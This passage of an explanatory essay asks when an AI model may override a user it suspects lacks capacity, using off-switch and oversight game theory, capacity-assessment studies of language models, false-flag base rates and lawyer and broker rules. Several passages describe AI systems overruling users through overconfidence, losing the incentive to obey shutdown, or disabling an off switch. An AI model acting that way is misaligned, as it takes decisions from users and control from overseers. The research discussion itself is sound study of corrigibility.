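| Estimated value of freezing without asking | 1 | 8.5 |
| Estimated value of asking, if e = 0.1 | 5.7 | 8.45 |
| Error rate above which it stops asking | about 0.46 | about 0.095 |

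If the user errs one time in ten, the overconfident assistant freezes the account. Freezing it is actually worth 1, while asking her would have been worth 5.7. The assistant judged her error rate correctly but overruled her because it was too sure about the fraud.

An error in the other estimate can be as harmful. An assistant that correctly puts fraud at 0.7 but thinks the user is wrong half the time will value asking her at 0.5 and freeze the account. If she is actually wrong only one time in ten, it loses the same 4.7 points. The assistant may also make both mistakes at once. An odd message from the user could make fraud look more likely and her judgment look worse, although it is only one piece of evidence.

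The point at which the machine stops deferring depends on its confidence in its own view and its estimate of human error, and the machine supplies both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, but they also find that making the agent as uncertain as possible would make it much less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for safeguards that depend on fewer things being right, such as one small module that engineers have verified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise finds that deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

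The direction of the user's errors matters too. Suppose she never agrees to a freeze she doesn't need, but sometimes refuses one she does need because she trusts the swindler. Asking is then worth 7 − 7e, where e is now the share of needed freezes she refuses. Asking beats acting alone until she refuses about 86% of them, because her veto still protects her from the assistant's worst mistake, freezing a legitimate payment. An assistant that used one overall error rate for her would miss this.

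In the game, unlike in capacity law, the human's choice matters only as evidence of her utility. A capable user who is bad at choosing pension funds might err often enough for the robot to overrule her, but under the Mental Capacity Act she doesn't lose the right to choose by choosing poorly. Even perfect estimates of her utility would therefore not establish that the robot was entitled to decide for her.

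### Obedience and performance

The off-switch game has only one round. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the human prefers. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it carries out an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much more utility it achieves for the human, on average, than a robot that carries out every order.

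A robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying some of the time. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, given a correct model of the human, never does worse than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless the human is rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it carries out only the orders that are best for her. It eventually gains most with people who make the most mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders reveal less about what they want.

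Taken at face value, this means that an assistant should obey an impaired user least, but the proof assumes that the assistant has a correct model of the user. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models. The simulated human cared about ten features of each outcome, which in real life might include cost or comfort. Robots whose models omitted some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

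Suppose the assistant's model of the user covers savings, fees and investment returns but not companionship. No weighting of those three features would justify sending $40,000 to a man she met online. The robots in this study never carry out an order that no possible preferences would justify, so an assistant built this way would always refuse the payment. It would treat the order as the user's mistake because its model leaves out companionship.

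Milli and colleagues propose a partial check. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and records how often it would have followed each one if it had learned only from that order. If the share is well below 100%, the robot is probably missing something the human cares about and should go on obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and didn't hurt the others' performance after the trial period. The check works with a simple learning method that looks for the preferences that best explain the human's orders. Unlike the theoretically best robot, a robot using this method behaves the same even if it wrongly guesses how error-prone she is. The proof of this result assumes that her errors are random and grow rarer as the stakes rise.

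"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for an assistant that suspects incapacity, because its model is most likely to leave out something the user cares about when the user makes an unusual choice.

### Unusual preferences or faulty reasoning?

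A longer list of features would help the assistant but wouldn't be enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone without already knowing how rational she is. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly the same actions. The user's $40,000 transfer fits all of these accounts:

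- She values company more than savings and reasons well.
- She values her savings and reasons badly about this man.
- She wants nothing at all and acts out of habit.
- She wants the reverse of what the first account supposes and always picks the option she likes least.

Nobody would believe the last two accounts, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. A program for "she wants nothing and does what she does" is about as short as any that fits her behaviour. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to specify when she is overconfident, how badly she plans and what sways her. They argue for this last claim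 but don't prove it, and program length depends partly on the programming language. Their proof that many accounts fit the same behaviour doesn't depend on that claim or on the choice of language.

More data of the same kind doesn't help either. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories make the same predictions, no observation can change their relative probability. If an assistant starts out thinking a user is twice as likely to be confused as generous, and both explanations predict the same behavior, ten years of her messages will leave the odds at two to one.

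In ordinary life, the two accounts usually predict different behavior somewhere. A confused user might forget the man's name or send the money twice. But such differences count as evidence only if the observer has ruled out strange forms of irrationality, such as planning perfectly except when dealing with this man. People routinely judge each other's rationality and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. Some earlier researchers made such assumptions by supposing that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and then estimated the biases and preferences together. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats a person's choices as signals of both her tastes and how rational she is, but it assumes that the game's parameters are common knowledge.

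Capacity law makes normative assumptions, including the presumption that the user has capacity. To learn anything from her explanation of the transfer, an assessor must assume that it reflects her actual reasons. A letter she wrote five years ago about how to handle her money helps only if her earlier wishes should count now, and Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about whether they should. Differences over such assumptions may be one reason physicians who watched the same interviews with Alzheimer's patients so often disagreed.

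Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. These opposite aims produce the same move. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure could tell the aims apart by checking whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided they knew which part of the procedure represented each.

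Nobody can read a user's mind like this, but a medical examination can provide a little of the same kind of evidence. If the user has delirium, an assessor has a reason, independent of disliking her choice, to expect her reasoning to be faulty. The Mental Capacity Act's impairment requirement calls for this kind of evidence. A diagnosis still doesn't show that the illness caused this payment, and a chat assistant usually can't make a diagnosis.

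### Private knowledge, repeated dealings and other people

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which leaves out much of what would matter in a real dispute. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side private knowledge and find that a robot that plays optimally sometimes acts without asking, even when the human never makes a mistake.

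In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. If the assistant always asks, she does best by approving only when she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

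Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. If the robot observes everything the human observes, it never needs to defer. A developer might easily treat years of a user's messages and bank records as everything she knows, and so build an assistant that has no reason to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If the robot can learn about the human's preferences elsewhere, it may do best to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide.

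People also learn from earlier rounds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a person with limited attention should supervise a machine, without relying on the machine's uncertainty about her preferences. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private knowledge on both sides and a cost for asking. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to break, so fetching an item from the shelf would be worth −840 to its operator. She can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and values a safe retrieval at 430, so she expects the job to be worth 49 and would approve it if asked. Because asking costs 100 and wouldn't change her decision, the robot fetches the item without asking, and the load falls into the aisle.

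If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it detects danger, she would stop it whenever it asked. Over many rounds she can learn this from the robot's habits or from the accidents. A user who dismisses her assistant's fifth fraud warning of the week may be in a similar position. If the first four were false alarms, ignoring the fifth is reasonable, but the assistant might count that as another of her errors, and its estimate of e would then partly reflect its own poor warnings.

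These models mostly treat the person's preferences as fixed, although the assistant can influence them. Neth notes that a proposal might change what Alice wants, which gives the robot a reason to make her easier to please. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a "darker side" to the argument against blind obedience, because a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

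*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot that tries to preserve people's power instead of guessing what they want. A person's power depends on how many goals they could achieve and how reliably. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has three bits of power, since 2³ = 8. The objective covers many people, gives more weight to those with little power, and allows for behaviour that changes in response to the robot's actions. An assistant with this objective would count both a frozen account and an empty one as losses to the user. It would also need a model of how people act on each goal they might have, which Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies it can't get from behaviour alone. Heitzig and Potham analyse simplified situations and leave practical tests to later work.

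Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left a second human to future research. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds more players, but they are adversaries, not people the robot could consult about the user. In the account example, suppose the user is wrong half the time, a neutral reviewer is wrong one time in ten, and the delay from asking the reviewer subtracts one point. Asking the user is worth 0.5, freezing without asking is worth 1, and asking the reviewer is worth 5.7 − 1 = 4.7. In the two-player game, an assistant that can't rely on the user's answer has to decide alone, but here it can do much better by asking the reviewer.

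An overconfident assistant wouldn't take that option. If it puts fraud at 0.95, it values freezing at 8.5 and the reviewer's answer at 8.45, even if the review is free and instant. So a rule that requires review must apply whatever the assistant's estimates are. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets a similar requirement for a many-round version of the off-switch game. The robot must shut down if either side chooses shutdown, and it must never disable or hide the switch. These rules would protect a capable user from an assistant that wrongly thought she was confused, but they would also let a confused user, or a swindler with her phone, switch the assistant off just before the payment.

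## How accurately can AI systems tell that someone lacks capacity?

An assistant deciding when to stop deferring to its user needs to estimate how likely the user is to be wrong. Researchers have only begun to test whether AI systems can judge capacity. In the most relevant test so far, language models agreed with doctors most of the time, but doctors had already examined the people and recorded their findings. An assistant that receives an odd message about $40,000 has no such record.

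### Language models and a Turkish medical board

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 234 real cases that Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital. In each case, a board made up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a specialist in forensic medicine had examined the person and recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code. Two forensic specialists turned each file into a short anonymous summary that left out the board's conclusion. Each model read the summary and the relevant law and chose an outcome. The table shows how often each model chose the same outcome as the board.

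| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship for mental illness or deficiency | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, for old age, disability or illness | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Legal adviser for major transactions | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Guardianship for addiction or squandering money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
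| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All cases | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.73. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because recommending full guardianship for everybody would have matched the board 66% of the time. The diagnosis was also a strong clue to the board's recommendation, since the board recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia.

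When the models erred, they tended to choose too restrictive a measure. About two thirds of their errors confused full guardianship with guardianship at the person's own request, and they mostly chose full guardianship when the board had chosen the milder measure. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to what people could still decide. But the legal difference between the two measures is whether the person asked for a guardian, and the vignettes didn't include this because the court files didn't reliably record it.

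ChatGPT and Claude also missed 15 of the 18 people for whom the board recommended a legal adviser. A person with a legal adviser must consult them before making gifts, lending money or selling property. An adviser would be the natural middle option for a user who manages her groceries well but wants to give $40,000 to a stranger. But the models recommended some restriction for only one to three of the 34 people the board said needed none.

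Aydogan and colleagues ran these tests between December 2025 and February 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better on the same vignettes. The Turkish categories also describe a person's general legal status, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can judge capacity for a particular payment.

### Other comparisons with clinicians

Older models did much worse on a broader set of questions. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 imaginary cases about patient autonomy at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Six were about capacity to consent and seven about refusals of treatment. ChatGPT-4o gave the same yes-or-no answer as the majority of five physicians in 27 cases, LLaMA 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.32. The models agreed with one another far more often,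 with a kappa of 0.73, so a second model's agreement would have been poor evidence that the first was right.

The researchers then rewrote their prompts until the results stopped improving, and the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. The models would probably do less well on new cases, because the researchers measured the improvement on the same cases they used to refine the prompts.

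One of the rewrites shows that the models had been overlooking consent and authority. A teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because the operation would help the girl. When they asked whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority, it answered no, because her parents had to agree. The second question mentioned consent and authority explicitly, but a user who types "send it today, please" gives her assistant no such hint that her capacity might be in doubt.

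Even clinicians often can't judge capacity from records. For *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians read the records of 2,000 emergency patients aged 65 or over at a Boston hospital. They agreed that 373 had capacity and 335 lacked it, and classed the other 1,292 (65%) as uncertain.

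Sandlin and colleagues also built software that estimated each patient's risk of lacking capacity from vital signs, urgency, means of arrival and ChatGPT's reading of the main complaint. They set it to flag at most 15% of patients, to avoid flagging people who had capacity. In a test on 284 patients, it wrongly flagged 7 of the 150 with capacity and missed 97 of the 134 without it. These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy, because the test left out every patient whose capacity was uncertain and the clinicians had used some of the same information to judge capacity.

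Models may be more likely than clinicians to answer that they can't tell. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models, which read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, with 108 early-career clinicians, who watched the recordings. The two best models agreed with an expert panel on 72% of items, which put them ahead of about 64% of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to report symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered that they couldn't assess an item, sometimes when the transcript contained enough evidence to do so. For an assistant, wrongly answering "can't tell" is safer than reporting symptoms that aren't there, provided that it doesn't treat "can't tell" as a reason to take over the person's decisions.

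AI systems can score well on average and still disagree about many individuals. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with various prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, which scored 189 interviews for depression. Pairs of raters that each met a standard threshold for accuracy gave different screening results for 40% of participants, on average. Depression is a different question from capacity, but the result suggests that whether a user is judged to have capacity could depend on which assistant she uses.

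### From a case file to a chat window

The sample vignette in the Turkish study describes a 72-year-old woman who has had Alzheimer's disease for five years. It lists her drugs, gives her score of 17 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and reports that doctors found her disoriented, with impaired insight and judgment. Doctors had therefore done much of the assessment before any model received the case. The model also received the information that her capacity was in question and that a court had considered the matter serious enough to refer.

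An assistant sees messages and payments, but it may not know that its user started a new sleeping pill on Monday, that she dictates her messages and doesn't check them, or that her nephew sometimes uses her phone. A garbled message might come from confusion or from a bad microphone. *The role of telehealth models, including teleneuropsychology, in assessing decision-making capacity*, a review of remote assessment, notes that assessors of older people with cognitive impairments often have to allow for poor hearing or eyesight, language problems and education, and to consider what information they can get from others and how reliable it is.

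An assistant has two advantages over a visiting doctor. It can compare this week's messages with those from three years ago, and it is present when the user makes the decision, whereas a doctor may arrive days later. How much these advantages help depends on how much evidence of decline ordinary conversations and bank records contain.

In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 or over about their lives, work and health. Each person had already said whether they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline. The best language-model method predicted this answer correctly for 23 of the 31 people in the final test, while guessing "no" for everyone would have been right for 20. Models that used questionnaires, cognitive tasks and personality measures did better than those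 that used the interviews. An assistant would face a harder task, because this chatbot asked some people directly about their concentration and everyday difficulties, and its designers had drawn on established memory tests.

Bank records contain signs of decline, but these are clearest in large groups. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine et al., 2025) compared 16,742 customers of a British bank who had lost financial capacity with 50,226 similar customers not known to have lost it. Over the five years before their agents registered a power of attorney with the bank, fewer people in the first group spent money on clothes, hotels or gardening, and they logged in to online banking about one time fewer a month. Some differences appeared ten years before registration. The first group also reported more fraud, but only about three more reports a month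 for every 10,000 customers.

None of this shows that a particular person has lost capacity. Someone who stops booking hotels may have early dementia, a sick husband or a new dog. Trendl and colleagues didn't test whether software could pick out individuals, and they had no medical diagnoses of the customers. The bank's records of lost capacity were based on what customers' agents had told it. Software trained on such records would learn to predict agents' judgments, including any that were mistaken or self-interested.

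Records are more useful when someone also talks to the person. For *The WALLET Study*, researchers reviewed older people's current-account statements, noted patterns and then asked about them in an interview. This let them establish with a high degree of certainty whether each person had lost wealth or suffered financial exploitation. They concluded that their data didn't support simply declaring that people with memory loss lack financial capacity. By the same reasoning, an assistant that notices an unusual run of payments has reason to ask its user about them.

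### Distress is not incapacity

AI companies already look for signs of serious mental trouble in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the two groups overlap somewhat. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used these data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

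OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the thing measured is so rare. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health conversations. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable, while two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. These ratings concern how a model should respond to a troubled user, so they don't show how reliably anyone can tell that a user is psychotic, let alone that the user lacks capacity.

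Many people in distress can still make decisions. A widow who cries while sorting out her husband's pension may understand the whole form. A man in severe pain may refuse an ambulance because he has been through three hospital stays and doesn't want a fourth. Crying or being in pain would not by itself meet the Mental Capacity Act's test for lacking capacity. Someone who believes that aircraft are watching her house may also still know exactly how much she owes the electricity company.

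People can also lack capacity without being distressed. A person with dementia may be cheerful while she sends the same cheque twice, and a system that only detects distress would miss her.

Distress can still affect capacity. Severe depression, mania or panic may leave someone unable to weigh a decision that she could have made last month, so an assistant that sees signs of any of them has good reason to check. Someone who talks about suicide may also need help at once, whether or not she can manage her money. But if an assistant treated every suicidal user as incapable of managing her bank account, people would quickly learn not to tell it how they felt.

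### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that a million users each face a decision and that 1,000 of them lack capacity for it. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks them all. That sensitivity is far higher than the doctors in Lausanne and Nagoya achieved.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks capacity | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Has capacity | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
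| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds nearly everyone it is meant to find, but only 950 of its 50,900 flags (1.9%) are correct. If an assistant locked the account of every flagged user, it would lock out more than 52 capable people for each person it protected. To make half the flags correct without missing more people, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

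As with the Lausanne doctors' findings, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common incapacity is among the people checked. Sandlin and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.8% of healthy older people lack the capacity to make medical decisions. In that group, the same detector's flags would be right about 35% of the time. Among medical inpatients, of whom about 26% lack capacity, they would be right about 87% of the time. In Turkey, the board recommended some restriction for 85% of the people it saw. Such differences are another reason why good results on cases from courts or hospitals don't carry over to the general public.

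The more often a detector checks a capable user, the more likely it is to wrongly flag her at least once. If it had a 5% false-positive rate and its errors were independent, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag over 20 payments. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a few users with unusual habits would be flagged repeatedly while most people never would be.

A flag still raises the chance that the 74-year-old user lacks capacity from 0.1% to 1.9%, and evidence about her in particular can raise it much further. Suppose the detector flags her, and she then asks whether her late husband has approved the payment. Suppose also that half of the people who lack capacity for such a payment would say something like this, compared with 1% of those who have it. Among the flagged users, about 475 incapable people and 500 capable ones would make the remark, so the chance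 that she lacks capacity is now about 49%.

The assistant explains the payment clearly and asks her who will receive the money. Suppose 80% of the incapable people in this group and 5% of the capable ones would fail to answer correctly. That is about 380 incapable people and 25 capable ones, so if she fails, the chance that she lacks capacity rises to 94%. If she answers correctly, it falls to about 17%.

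These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Plenty of widows who have capacity talk about their husbands in the present tense. The calculation also assumes that each clue adds new information. If the detector flagged the user because of her remark about her husband, the assistant would count that remark twice by using it to confirm the flag. It could make the same mistake by treating several odd messages from one bad night as separate clues.

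### Do assistants leave important decisions to users?

If most suspicions of incapacity are wrong, it matters how readily assistants take over decisions in general. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. One of these, "Defer Important Decisions", is leaving major choices to the user.

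In each of the 500 tests of this behaviour, a simulated user asked the model to make an important life decision and said they would act on the answer. In early trials, the models consistently left such decisions to the user. The researchers therefore had the simulated users give reasons why the model should choose, for example that they were under too much stress. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then graded each reply by deducting points from ten.

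The average score was 39.2%. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%, but models from the same company could differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 80.5%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 17.3%. Newer models weren't reliably better. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.2%, and Claude 4.1 Opus, from August 2025, scored 57.8%.

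A low score arguably isn't always a fault. A user who asks for a recommendation has made a choice, and an assistant that refuses to give one may only annoy her. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and they discourage developers from treating the scores as targets. The tests also used single messages in English from invented users, so they can't show what happens after months of reliance on an assistant.

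The newest models in *HumanAgencyBench* date from August 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for later models. The broader *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models did worst in its "Cognition & Judgment" and "Agency & Purpose" areas, and they failed to preserve users' autonomy on several related measures.

In the *HumanAgencyBench* tests, the user invites the model to decide. In an override, the assistant would instead act against the user's wishes after concluding that she was confused. No published benchmark appears to test how often assistants would do this or how often they would be right.

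## What can an agent do on suspicion without taking control?

An assistant that concludes from a few odd messages that its user lacks capacity will usually be wrong. It may still be right to worry, so it needs responses that do little harm if the suspicion is mistaken. American lawyers and stockbrokers have rules for this situation, and OpenAI has built alert systems for ChatGPT that resemble those rules in some ways.

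### What a lawyer may do

Suppose the user mentions the $40,000 to the lawyer who is updating her will. He works for her and must keep her affairs confidential, so he ordinarily can't call her sister. Model Rule 1.14, part of the American Bar Association's template for state rules on lawyers' conduct, makes an exception to this duty. The association's delegates adopted a rewritten version on 9 February 2026 (American Bar Association, *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). Stanley (2026) asks Michigan to adopt the new text and sets it out in full in *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments*.

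The lawyer must keep up an ordinary relationship with the client as far as reasonably possible, which includes following her decisions about what she wants to achieve. He may take protective action only if he reasonably believes three things:

1. She has "decision-making limitations", meaning substantial difficulty understanding or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, even with support.
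2. She is at risk of substantial physical, financial or other harm unless someone acts.
3. She cannot adequately act in her own interest to address that risk.

Suppose the user gets lost whenever the man explains her investments, but she has already agreed to send him nothing until her sister has met him. She may meet the first condition, but she is dealing with the risk herself, so the lawyer is not permitted to go behind her back.

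An American lawyer doesn't need a doctor's finding to act on a reasonable belief that his client's capacity is diminished. The official comments let him rely on his own observations, and suggest that he consider whether she can explain her reasoning, whether her state of mind varies, and whether the decision fits her long-standing values. He should not ordinarily rely on a diagnosis alone. An English agent can also act on a reasonable belief, but can make the decision for the principal, while the American lawyer is mainly allowed to seek help.

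The comments suggest that he could talk to her family, a doctor or an adult protective agency, propose a period for reconsideration, or help her sign a power of attorney. He may reveal only what he reasonably believes necessary to protect her, and before he talks to anyone he should work out whether that person is likely to act against her interests. A sister who expects to inherit the $40,000 might well do so. He must also tell the client what protective action he has taken and consider whether he now has to withdraw. An assistant that messaged the sister without ever telling the user would not meet this standard.

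The comments are stricter about emergencies in which someone is too impaired to hire a lawyer. A lawyer may then step in only if the person has no other lawyer or representative available, and only as far as necessary to preserve the status quo or avoid imminent and irreparable harm. The lawyer ordinarily wouldn't seek payment, which removes one incentive to judge a situation an emergency.

### Why the lawyer shouldn't become the guardian

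The old rule named guardianship as an example of protective action, and Stanley argues that some lawyers read the example as a recommendation. The new rule gives no examples. CNA's *Autonomy, Accommodation, and Avoidable Liability* (2026), written for lawyers who buy malpractice insurance, warns that if a lawyer seeks guardianship too early, the client can sue the lawyer for ignoring instructions, disclosing secrets or causing financial harm. Fear of liability can therefore discourage lawyers from intervening as well as encourage them to.

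A legal-ethics blog post, *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026), concludes that the analysis under the new version remains essentially the same. The insurer CNA reads the rule as directing lawyers to try less restrictive alternatives first, but that preference appears in the comments. The rule requires only that the action be reasonably necessary. The blog is probably right that the test for when a lawyer may act is essentially the same, but lawyers will probably feel obliged to try the less restrictive alternatives first, as CNA's reading implies. Each state decides whether to adopt the new text, and several were considering it in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

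The North Carolina State Bar's *RPC 157* describes a client who hired a lawyer to obtain social security benefits and then wouldn't cash the cheques, despite obviously needing the money. The client also forbade the lawyer to seek a guardian, to arrange for someone else to receive the payments, or even to discuss the problem with the family. Under the new model rule, the financial harm would be easy to show, but the lawyer would still need grounds for believing that the client has trouble making decisions, since a client who thinks the government overpaid and will want the money back may be reasoning well.

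If guardianship becomes necessary, the ethics opinions are meant to keep the lawyer from gaining power over the client. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 96-404 (1996) allows a lawyer to ask a court to appoint a guardian for a client who has become incompetent, but only as a last resort. According to Spahn's summary, the lawyer may not represent someone else who is seeking the guardianship, so the user's lawyer couldn't file a petition for the user's sister. The Oregon State Bar gives the same advice and adds that, with a narrow exception, a lawyer should not seek appointment as the client's guardian.

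A lawyer who petitioned for guardianship and then became guardian would have judged his own client incapable, persuaded a court to agree, and taken control of her money, perhaps while charging for his time. The client would also lose an advocate. Under the new comments, if someone else petitions for guardianship and the client objects, her lawyer may not support the petition and must argue for what she wants. A guardian ad litem typically argues for a person's best interests, and the comments warn that a lawyer who takes that role while also acting as her personal counsel may end up in an "ethically untenable position".

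The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 746* (2001) covers a lawyer who already holds a client's power of attorney. He is the closest human equivalent of an assistant with the user's bank login. He may not petition for a guardian without the client's consent unless he determines that she is incapacitated, that there is no practical way to protect her through the power of attorney or otherwise, and that nobody else is available to petition. An agent that can already pay the user's bills should use that authority first, and leave any request to a court for more authority to someone else if possible.

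### Brokers can hold a payment

Unlike the lawyer, a broker can stop the money for a while. FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a "specified adult". The term covers everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

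At 74, the user qualifies by age alone. If her $40,000 were in a brokerage account, the firm could hold the transfer without assessing her capacity, as long as it had good reason to think the man was exploiting her. The drawback is that the firm can also delay the instructions of an older customer who is fully capable. The rule doesn't cover ordinary bank accounts.

The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The hold can last 15 business days, and 10 more if the review supports the firm's suspicion. If the firm has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court, it can add another 30, for a maximum of 55 business days, or 11 weeks.

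FINRA (2026) asked the SEC on 13 August to approve longer holds under Rule 2165 and a new kind of hold for all adults:

| | Rule 2165 now | Rule 2165 as proposed | New Rule 2166 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers | 65 or over, or impaired | 65 or over, or impaired | Any adult |
| What the firm must reasonably believe | Financial exploitation | Financial exploitation | Fraud |
| Longest hold | 55 business days (11 weeks) | 145 business days (29 weeks) | 10 business days (2 weeks) |

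The extra time under Rule 2165 would come in three periods of 30 business days. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), the firm could use this time only if it kept following up with the authority handling the case, had received no response, and still reasonably believed that the exploitation was continuing. It would also have to notify the customer's contacts once a hold passed 55 days.

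The case for longer holds is that investigations of financial exploitation can take longer than a year, as the National Adult Protective Services Association told FINRA. Opponents argue that the delay hurts the customer. Chris Iacovella, head of the trade group American Securities Association, objected in March to "months-long freezes" on investors who he said had done everything right. State securities regulators support stronger protections, but their association, NASAA (2026), asked FINRA for clearer oversight requirements and for guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief.

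A short hold needs much less evidence than a freeze with no end date. In the earlier account example, freezing the account was worth +10 to the user if the recipient was a swindler and −20 if he was her roofer, so a freeze made sense only if the probability of fraud was above two thirds. Suppose instead that the payment waits two days while someone phones the roofer, that this check always reveals the truth, and that the delay does only 1 point of harm to an honest customer. The hold is then worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the hold drags on for weeks, the harm to an honest customer climbs back towards 20 points, because the roofer takes another job and rain gets in.

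A hold doesn't let the firm spend the money or decide where it goes, but the firm still has some interest in the outcome. Many firms earn fees on the assets they hold and could face complaints if a customer lost her savings, so delay may suit them. The firm also conducts the internal review itself, and only the later stages depend on somebody outside.

### The contact on file

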